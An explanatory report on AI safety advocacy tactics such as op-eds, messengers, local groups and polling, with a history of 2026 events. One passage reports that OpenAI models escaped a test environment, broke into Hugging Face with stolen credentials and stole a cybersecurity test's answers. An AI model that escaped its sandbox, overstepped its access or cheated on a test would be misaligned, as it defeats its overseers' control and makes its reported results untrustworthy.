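# Which advocacy tactics work for AI safety campaigns: expert op-eds, local groups, social media pressure and small first steps

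## Who campaigns on AI safety and what a tactic can change

AI safety campaigns try to persuade the public, lawmakers and AI companies to act on the dangers of advanced AI. Most began in 2023 or later. The groups behind them are mostly small, and they disagree about how much AI development to stop and whether ordinary voters should help stop it.

Two technical worries lie behind most of the campaigning. The first is misalignment, which means that an AI system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show only once the system has more freedom to act. The second is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, and each generation arrives faster than people could have built it. Each problem makes the other worse. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan,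 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, says it would be "insane" to hand that work over fully to a system that is not clearly aligned. Campaigners most fear superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which nobody could control and which might kill everyone. Many of them also talk about job losses, scams and surveillance, which already concern more voters.

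### The groups and their opponents

- PauseAI wants an international treaty that halts the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until developers can show that it is safe. Its volunteers write to politicians, hand out leaflets and hold lawful protests. Two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, count a presence in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000 in three years.
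- PauseAI US is a separate organisation with the same demand. It trains volunteers to run local groups and to lobby their own representatives. PauseAI US expects most of its effect to come from making milder safety measures easier to pass.
- ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its staff, fewer than 15 people, write to lawmakers who have never heard of them, brief those who agree to meet and ask them to back a public statement.
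- Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in the United States in January 2026, wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Humans in Control (2026) describes a "snowflake" method: paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead teams of their own. Its nearer target is the 2028 presidential election.
- Pull the Plug is a British group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, as Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported. It has about 300 members and favours direct action, such as interrupting industry events.
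- Stop the AI Race asks the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if all the others pause too. It holds rallies in San Francisco, including one that Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, covered in September.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research non-profit, much older than the campaign groups. Its researchers have worked out a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, which Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented. Its leaders also write for the public and meet lawmakers.
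- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wants government oversight of AI and works through open letters, coalitions and advertising. It paid for an $8 million American campaign that Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, described.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, wants governments to treat extinction from AI as a global priority. Its best-known method is the very short statement with very eminent signatories.

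Not everyone who takes the risks seriously wants a pause. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a split between those who want to stop the race to superintelligence and those who think the race is inevitable and would rather have their own company or country win it safely.

The best-funded organised opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal rules to replace differing state laws. Donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its issue-advertising offshoot, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors, according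 to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Industry money also supports candidates who favour stricter rules. Public First, a network that backs them, got half of the $80 million that Scripps News traced from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, by its own count, while its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million. We can't learn much from either network's success rate. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of them held safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 won. The two networks opposed each other in several primaries, most notably one in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost that race by four points after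 Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

### From the open letters to the autumn of 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI started the same year on a chat server.

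The policy gains of the next two years came mostly from people working inside institutions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and the safety testing in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It also reports that President Trump rescinded the order and that the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. American states went further than Congress. California and New York passed safety laws for the most advanced AI in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois added a requirement for outside auditors, according to a California State Senate press release.

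Public campaigning grew in early 2026. About 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London in February. In March, trade unions, Christian groups and AI safety organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), an unusually wide coalition for the field.

In July 2026, as Nolan reported, OpenAI admitted that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. The models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Campaigners and headline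 writers called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, disagreed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying that the system had done what its operators asked, but by cheating. His description is arguably also more useful for a campaign, because it is accurate and still worrying.

Within days, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI that autumn. In NBC's exit poll for the November midterms, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

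### Four things a tactic can change

Opinion is which side people take on an issue. Salience is how important they think it is compared with other issues. Participation is what they do about it, such as joining a group or ringing a lawmaker's office. Decisions are what lawmakers and companies end up doing, such as casting a vote, passing a law or delaying a release.

An op-ed (an opinion article by someone from outside the newspaper's staff) can change a reader's opinion without changing how she votes or what her representative does. Suppose a woman reads one and decides that the government should slow AI companies down. Her rent has just gone up, so she still votes on housing. Her brother does put AI first, but he has never contacted his representative and nobody asks him to. Their neighbour writes a letter, but the representative has had eleven letters about AI and nine hundred about a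 hospital, and she votes with her party.

American polls in the autumn of 2026 found wide support for slowing AI, but voters ranked many other issues above it. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, relayed a national poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In the same post, the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime, even after a week in which its salience had risen as much as in the whole previous year. Support also depends on the question asked. When CNBC asked registered voters whether companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, 52% said yes and 32% preferred to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

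Lawmakers, too, can agree with a campaign without deciding to act on it. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told a PauseAI conference in Brussels that she shared the group's position but needed more public support.

But a campaign does not have to work through the four in order. ControlAI goes straight to lawmakers, even though most of their voters have never raised the subject. Da Rui and Fournes, who argue strongly for a mass movement, accept that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They argue that AI is different because the opponents of a moratorium have far more money.

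### Which evidence to trust

The evidence on tactics comes in four kinds, here from strongest to weakest.

1. A field experiment randomly assigns a real campaign activity, for example which of 200 districts get phone calls, and measures what people then do. Because chance decides who gets the calls, a difference too large to be luck must come from the calls.
2. A survey experiment shows randomly chosen respondents different material and compares their answers. It isolates the effect of a message just as cleanly. But the result is an answer on a form, usually minutes later, and people who tick "strongly agree" may never do anything else.
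3. A comparison with other campaigns sets one record beside similar ones. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* does this with eight other British campaigns that sought lawmakers' signatures, and *Go Mobilize* draws lessons from protests against genetically modified crops. Causes differ in timing, in opponents and in luck, and no comparison removes all of that.
4. Practitioners' own reports say what a group did and what followed. ControlAI (2026) reports that about one in two of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. Nobody else could supply that number. Still, lawmakers who accept a meeting may be the sympathetic ones, and the same post appeals for donors.

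It is always hard to know what would have happened without a campaign. New volunteers at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to *Pull the plug*, a Guardian report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. It would be a mistake to credit that jump to any leaflet PauseAI was handing out at the time.

This ranking reflects only how well a study shows that a tactic caused an effect. It doesn't account for how closely the study relates to AI, which is a serious problem because the best experiments come from campaigns on other issues. A campaign for an AI treaty might learn less from a flawless trial of ways to increase voter turnout in the US than from a rough account by someone who has campaigned for such a treaty.

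### Whether to campaign to the public at all

For years the AI safety field deliberately avoided public attention. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributes this partly to a fear that attention would set off a race to build the technology the field was warning about. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

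The argument for going public is that it gives lawmakers an incentive to act. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a policy expert who gives a European lawmaker an excellent briefing. The lawmaker believes it but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and none of her voters have mentioned the subject. Six months of letters from those voters might move her, even though a better briefing would not. Da Rui and Fournes add that a shocking event opens a short window for action, which only an existing movement can use. This is compatible with PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, which claims that public opinion is already favourable but that salience and organised participation are missing.

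In September 2025, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would link serious organisations to protesters whom officials regard as cranks. He also argued that it would make real public concern look like astroturf, or fake grassroots support, and that crude messages would take over the movement. He later clarified that he does not object to citizens who take up the issue themselves, only to funders and strategists who set out to manufacture a movement.

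By July 2026, Leicht had an example of a safety message going wrong. Two members of the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had drafted a bill that would turn the most ambitious state safety laws into federal law and, in exchange, override many other state laws on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group with ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the advertisements hardly mentioned the safety provisions, and one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht concedes that the bill would probably have failed anyway, but he worries that the advertisements will discourage other lawmakers from proposing unorthodox ways to make AI safer. That worry is fair, but a professional Washington group made the advertisements, which shows that messages can go wrong even without a mass movement to distort them.

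Polarisation is the more serious danger, at least in the United States. A federal law has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto, so opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. If AI safety became one party's cause, its supporters could lose votes they need, while the industry would still have enough to block a bill. PauseAI US has the same concern, and its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that the issue must at all costs avoid the path of climate change. By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, reported that Democrats won the midterms partly by running against the technology industry. But one observer of the Senate hearing found it extremely bipartisan, and Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over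 $2 million supporting him.

PauseAI has responded by imposing discipline on its chapters, which use nonpartisan language, sign a code of conduct and lose the right to the name if they break it. These rules don't bind people outside the chapters. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack at once.

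A better reply is that the public is angry about AI whether or not safety groups speak to it. If those groups stay silent, industry lobbyists and populist politicians will tell people what to be angry about, and a few violent individuals will act on their own. After the summer of 2026, it is hard to see how anyone could confine the subject to experts. Public alarm also didn't stop officials from meeting with safety advocates in those months. Nate Soares of MIRI used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that autumn a meeting he had planned with one representative grew to about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do. They came because of the news rather than an advertisement naming them, so the episode does little to answer Leicht's complaint about Trahan.

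## Writing and placing an op-ed

An op-ed requires little from a campaign beyond someone's time, and it can reach people who would never open the campaign's newsletter. Researchers have studied op-eds more carefully than most tactics, but almost always on subjects other than AI.

### From a decision to a published piece

Planning an op-ed starts with a decision that somebody is about to make. Suppose a state senator sits on a committee that will vote in March on a bill requiring outside audits of the most advanced AI systems, and she hasn't said how she will vote. The readers who matter are the senator, her staff and her constituents. A group that starts only with the aim of telling people about AI risk has no basis for choosing a newspaper, a publication date or a last paragraph.

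Once a group knows whom it wants to reach, choosing a paper is usually easy. A national paper suits an argument aimed at officials and journalists across the country. A local paper is better for winning one politician's vote, even in Congress. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) estimates that a typical op-ed in a large national outlet reaches about 400,000 people. Spread evenly over the 435 House districts, that is about 920 readers in each. If 4,000 people in one district read the op-ed in a local paper, it reaches about four times as many readers there.

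An outlet's prestige may matter less than campaigners expect. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* reports that unfamiliar outlets persuade people about as well as established ones once people read them. However, people avoid outlets they don't know. In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, researchers invented a news outlet and made it seem more credible to some readers than to others. Credibility seemed to make op-eds somewhat more persuasive on the more partisan topics, but not on a less politicised one. AI is still closer to the less politicised kind.

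Editors want a reason to run a piece this week. This news hook might be a hearing, a new report, a local employer's announcement or an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in. Scheduled events are easier to use because the author can offer the piece a week ahead. After a surprise, the author has a few days to place it, so a group that hopes to use one should keep a nearly finished draft that needs only a new opening.

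Many newspapers want 600 to 800 words, which leaves room for one argument and one request. In Coppock and colleagues' experiment, op-eds changed readers' views on the subject they covered but hardly at all on others, so an author can't count on a case for audits to win support for a treaty as well. The senator's constituent might argue that AI companies shouldn't audit themselves. She could cite how long OpenAI took to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests. She then answers the objection about cost, asks the senator by name to vote for the bill, and asks readers to ring the senator's office before the vote.

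The writer pitches the op-ed in a short email to the opinion editor, with the full text below. The email gives the argument in two sentences, the reason to run it now and her connection to the subject or the place. Living in the town may be enough for a local paper, though a professor's title might help elsewhere. Opinion editors normally expect an exclusive, so she offers the piece to one paper at a time, says when the offer expires and goes to the next paper if she hears nothing by then. Two or three working days is a reasonable wait for a piece tied to the news. An editor who accepts it will probably cut it and write the headline, so she should ask to see the edited version and check that the op-ed's request is still there.

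After publication, she sends the piece to the senator's technology staffer, repeats the request and asks for a meeting. Other supporters mention it when they call, and someone takes printed copies to the other committee members. Coppock and colleagues cite earlier research claiming that lawmakers routinely share op-eds during debates to persuade colleagues, so a friendly senator may want a copy too. The experiments on op-eds didn't test any of this follow-up, but it takes very little effort and gets the piece to the few people who will make the decision.

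### What an op-ed does to the people who read it

Coppock and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on two groups. For the first, they recruited 3,571 members of the public on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar per survey. The second was 2,181 unpaid participants, recruited by email, who worked in or near politics and finance, including journalists, law professors, congressional staff and bankers. These totals come from *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which lists ten corrections that don't change the paper's conclusions.

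Participants were randomly assigned to a control group, which read nothing, or to read one of five real op-eds, laid out as they had appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* or *Newsweek*. The writers all took libertarian positions. They wanted users rather than taxpayers to pay for railways and other infrastructure, complained that politicians bullied sceptical climate scientists, proposed a flat income tax of about 14%, wanted vouchers to replace the government's health service for veterans, and defended Wall Street. The version of the experiment for professionals left out the climate piece. Everyone then answered the same questions on all the op-eds' subjects.

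On an op-ed's own subject, readers moved towards the author's view by an average of 0.52 standard deviations among the public and 0.28 among the professionals. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and half of one is a large shift for a few minutes' reading.) Agreement with the author rose by about 20 percentage points among the public and 12 among the professionals. Effects ranged from 0.104 standard deviations, for the flat-tax piece among the professionals, to 0.698, for the Wall Street piece among the public. The climate piece moved the public least, at 0.276, perhaps because many Americans had already picked a side. If so, op-eds on AI will work better before the parties divide over it than after.

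Party made some difference. On seven-point scales, Republicans in the public sample moved 0.88 points towards the libertarian arguments and Democrats moved 0.58. *You might not think so, but reading op-eds can change your mind*, Cummings's summary for Yale, describes these shifts as roughly equal. That is generous, since Democrats, the less sympathetic readers, moved about two-thirds as far, though their shift is still impressive.

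The researchers asked the public sample the same questions again after 10 and 30 days, without showing them the op-ed a second time. About half the effect had faded by day 10, and hardly any more had faded by day 30. The researchers tentatively suggest that an op-ed briefly brings certain considerations to mind and also gives readers new information, and that only the information stays with them. They followed up with the professionals once, after 10 days, when about half the effect also remained.

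Two of the three authors worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato paid the participants, and its scholars wrote most of the op-eds. But it had agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found, and anyone can check the data, so I would not attribute the result to bias.

The larger limit is that the researchers gave participants the op-ed to read. In ordinary life, people skip an op-ed if the headline bores or annoys them, and Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may be an upper bound. They also calculate that about 0.2% of American adults read a successful op-ed, and that if a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points.

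A German experiment suggests that glancing at a news item may change what people believe about a fact but barely change their attitudes. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the home page of Focus Online, a very large news site, and randomly varied whether a short item on it was true or false. Of the people shown the true item on crime, 68.5% knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those shown the false one. Yet the two groups' attitudes and policy preferences barely differed, and the results for unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap were similar. The items were brief news reports that didn't argue for a position, so the results don't contradict the op-ed experiment. But many people who come across an op-ed see only the headline and a line or two, and for them the German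 result is probably the better guide.

### What publication does to public discussion

An op-ed can also start a conversation among people who never read it. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) tested this in a field experiment with 48 American news outlets, most of them small. Recruiting and working with the outlets took nearly five years.

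For each trial, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate, and each prepared an article. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose which one the outlets would publish in. The other week showed how much people would have discussed the area anyway. They ran 35 of these trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area.

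On the first day, posts rose by 19.4%. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts on average, an increase of 10.4% over a normal week. The paper's headline figure is 62.7% because it compares the week's extra posts with a single day's normal volume. The effect was gone by about the sixth day. The extra posts came from new people joining in, not just from the same people posting more, and Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles took.

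This may be the more encouraging of the two experiments for a campaign that worries more about salience than about opinion. But it measured Twitter posts, which are a weak indicator of voters' priorities. AI was not among the 11 policy areas, and Twitter in 2015 differed from X in 2026. The outlets ran reporting and investigations as well as opinion pieces. About three outlets also published together, so a single op-ed would presumably have less effect. A campaign could copy the joint timing by helping three people in three towns write their own pieces for the same week.

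A news hook helps to persuade an editor, but a campaign whose editor will take the piece in a quiet week has no strong reason to wait for one. In their experiment, King and colleagues ruled out breaking news and tended to choose quiet weeks, and the articles still had an effect.

### The cost of a changed mind

A group can compare op-eds with other tactics by dividing the cost of a piece by the number of people whose minds it changed. As an invented example, suppose the senator's constituent and her group spend $600 on her time and an editor, and 4,000 people actually read her op-ed. Agreement rises by 15 percentage points, so 600 readers change their minds at first. Half of that shift fades, which leaves 300 people at $2 each. If only 400 people read the piece, the same calculation gives 30 people at $20 each.

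The writing was equally good in both cases. Only the number of readers differed, and campaigns usually know least about that. Coppock and colleagues estimate that an op-ed in a national outlet costs 50 cents to $3 per changed mind. Their cheapest case assumes a $5,000 op-ed with 400,000 readers, and their more cautious one assumes $50,000 and 200,000 readers. They based the 400,000 on circulation figures, surveys of who reads the opinion pages, and a guess that one in four opinion-page readers reads any particular piece.

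Counting everyone who reads a newspaper can greatly overstate how many people an op-ed persuades. In 2021 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, placed two articles in Dutch newspapers with a claimed combined readership of 1.2 million. It noted that 15% to 20% of an op-ed's readers change their opinion and that about half of those changes last. If all 1.2 million people had read the articles, 90,000 to 120,000 would have changed their opinion lastingly. If one in 50 did, the total would be about 2,000. It is therefore more useful for an author to ask the newspaper for page views and reading times than to rely on its circulation.

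A group that focuses on a low cost per person persuaded can also overlook who those people are. Persuading thirty people in the senator's district at $20 each may be worth more to the campaign than persuading a thousand people elsewhere at 50 cents each, particularly if some of the thirty call her office.

### Tests of articles about AI risk

Early tests of AI articles reported large effects but had weak designs. Georgiadis's *Paper Summary* describes the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

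In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, including two op-eds from *Time*, on 50 Americans each. Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development raised the average estimate by about 11 points, while Barten and Yampolskiy's op-ed raised it by about 4. But both raised concern by the same amount, 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. With 50 readers each, a few extreme answers could account for the difference between the two increases in the estimate.

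Neither study had a control group. The researchers asked people what might cause human extinction, showed them an article or video about the dangers of AI and asked again. Most people can guess what answer the researchers expect. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by AI Impacts, illustrates this problem. Short arguments for AI risk raised people's estimates of disaster by about 1.3 points on average, but respondents found a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, about as compelling as the real ones.

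An earlier round of the same poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. That round had only 40 participants, but an author who mentions objections without answering them may leave readers less worried than before.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) had a much better design, with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States and a control group that saw no headlines. Seeing five headlines about AI catastrophe, each with a short introductory text, raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and participants remained more worried about those harms throughout. Campaigners can use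 this result to answer critics, who often say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

Other message tests support that last point. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children worked best and those about existential risk worst. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The order that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women was current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then emerging ones such as the Hugging Face break-in, then future catastrophe.

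An op-ed can follow that order by opening with a paragraph on jobs, but most of the piece has to be about the danger that the request would reduce. Readers in Coppock and colleagues' experiment hardly changed their minds about anything except the subject of the piece. An author who spends 600 words on jobs and one sentence on losing control of AI will probably win support for a jobs policy.

Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary magazine article about AI. Their views did not change significantly. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

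None of these studies combined a full op-ed about AI risk, a control group and a follow-up survey a month later. A campaign could run such a study. At the $1 per survey that Coppock and colleagues paid, surveying two groups of 600 people three times would cost $3,600 before fees, though participants would probably expect more now.

Even the better tests would be worth repeating, because readers have since become more aware of AI risk. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to name three possible causes of human extinction and counts those who mention AI without prompting. About 7% did so in December 2022. The figure for Americans later reached 24%, according to the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and then 34%, according to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. If an op-ed's lasting effect comes from the new information in it, a piece that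 says only that AI could be dangerous has less to offer than it did in 2023. Far fewer readers know what an audit bill says or how their own senator plans to vote.

### How op-eds fail

Most op-eds are never published. Cato, which employs people to edit and place op-eds, published 944 in 2015, and only 73 of those appeared in the ten leading newspapers. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, counted about 310 guest pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* combined in one month of 2026, and those had to cover every subject in the news. A volunteer should list three newspapers before she starts writing, including at least one small one. If all three reject the piece while the topic is still in the news, she can shorten it to a letter to the editor and ask somebody outside the group what was wrong with it.

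An op-ed may reach only people who already agree, as happens at public events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median Harvard audience member put the risk from unimpeded AI development at 50% before a talk on the subject and 70% after it. People who start at 50% don't represent the general public, and those who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. If every response to an op-ed comes from people on the group's own mailing list, the writer chose the wrong newspaper or a headline that put other readers off.

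Some authors persuade their readers but don't ask them to do anything. This mistake is easy to miss because the piece gets praise and feels like a success to its author. It shows at the senator's office, where nobody has called about the piece and the staff can't say what the author wanted.

Ghostwriting is common. Coppock and colleagues found that having an op-ed written and placed under someone else's name typically cost $5,000 to $25,000. Ghostwriting is a bad choice for a campaign that depends on real public concern, because if a reporter finds the same paragraphs under four constituents' names, the story will be about the astroturfing that Leicht warned of. Helping a nurse cut her own draft from 1,200 words to 700 doesn't carry that risk.

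AI-written text has become the more common temptation. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran articles through Pangram, an AI-writing detector. It flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces in the same three national papers, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. A year later, Albergotti found that Pangram rated 10 of the 310 guest pieces as at least 80% AI.

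Readers may not mind if AI wrote an op-ed. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that a policy message was just as persuasive when people knew that AI had written it. Editors are less forgiving. In City AM's *There should have been an op-ed here but you filed AI slop*, an opinion editor describes saving a slot for a promised piece, discovering that AI had written it and having an empty slot to fill on deadline. An editor in that position is unlikely to open the author's next email. Accuracy is also a problem, since Russell and colleagues found invented claims far more often in articles that the detector flagged. A group that warns the public about handing too much over to AI would also find it hard to explain why it used AI to write its op-ed. Authors should write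 their own drafts and keep the early versions in case a detector wrongly flags their work.

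## Choosing who speaks: experts, company insiders and people the audience knows

A state senator will react differently to the same 700-word article about an audit bill depending on whether its author is a computer scientist, an engineer who has just left an AI company, or the nurse who runs the clinic in her home town. She judges whether the author knows the subject, is honest, and is like her or her voters.

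Few speakers do well on all of these. An engineer at an AI company has seen models that the public hasn't, but her salary and shares depend on the company. She may be protecting her job if she says the models are safe, and if she calls them dangerous, sceptics suspect her of advertising how powerful they are or of wanting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The nurse has nothing to gain and half the town knows her, but she has never trained a model. Campaigners call someone like her a trusted messenger, a speaker the audience already knows or respects for reasons other than the campaign.

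Having a stake in an issue hurts a speaker's credibility less when they argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) showed people an argument about how much power prosecutors should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, but he did at least as well as the prosecutor when he argued for more. By the same logic, an AI employee's warning should persuade people who believe that giving it goes against her own interests. Much of the 2026 dispute over insiders was about whether their warnings did go against their interests.

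### Credentials and expert agreement

An expert's credentials help persuade people, though perhaps not for long. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles on questions such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all the topics, credible sources won over a net 23% of readers, compared with about 7% for suspect ones. Four weeks later the gap had closed, because agreement had fallen among students who had trusted the source and risen among those who had distrusted it. A professor's title therefore probably helps most when the decision is only days away.

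Audiences also decide who counts as an expert. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, described fictional scientists with elite degrees and professorships to about 1,500 Americans. They varied whether the scientist considered climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns a serious risk. People were much more willing to call him an expert when his conclusion matched their cultural group's view. The effect should be weaker for AI as long as Democrats and Republicans haven't taken opposite sides on it.

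Telling people that experts agree changes what they think experts believe much more than it changes their own views. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. Messages about expert consensus raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their own belief in the facts by 0.12. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among 10,527 people. The message worked well at correcting misperceptions of the consensus and changed beliefs slightly, but it didn't directly increase support for public action.

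A Czech experiment that measured what people did had a better result. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Doctors' Consensus Persistently Increases COVID-19 Vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines. The public's most common guess was 50%. The researchers told the true figure to a random part of a sample of 2,101 people and followed everyone for nine months. Vaccination was about four percentage points higher among those who had heard it. But the climate results are probably the better guide for AI campaigns, because people who change their minds about an AI treaty have to persuade a government, while those who change their minds about a vaccine can go and get one.

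AI campaigns have a harder problem because experts disagree about extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Campaigners can present that risk as alarming, but their opponents can use the same figure to argue that things will probably turn out fine.

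Public disagreement among experts reduces support for a policy even when few of them dissent. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that news of a modest dissenting minority made Americans less willing to back a policy. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told participants exactly how many economists took each side of a question. When he added a comment from one economist on each side, participants became worse at telling lopsided panels from divided ones, although they could still see the numbers. A television debate between one professor who is worried about AI and one who isn't will presumably have the same effect.

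A campaign can avoid this by asking experts to speak about a claim that most of them accept. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers human extinction so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. But he thinks AI companies aren't watching their models closely enough and should be more open about what happens inside them. A campaign for outside audits could put him on a panel with someone who expects extinction, and the senator would hear both of them criticise how the companies supervise their models. If the campaign had told her that all experts fear extinction, Lambert's views would have contradicted it.

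### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that no company or country would slow down alone. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means for companies or states to control, by agreement, how fast the most advanced AI is developed.

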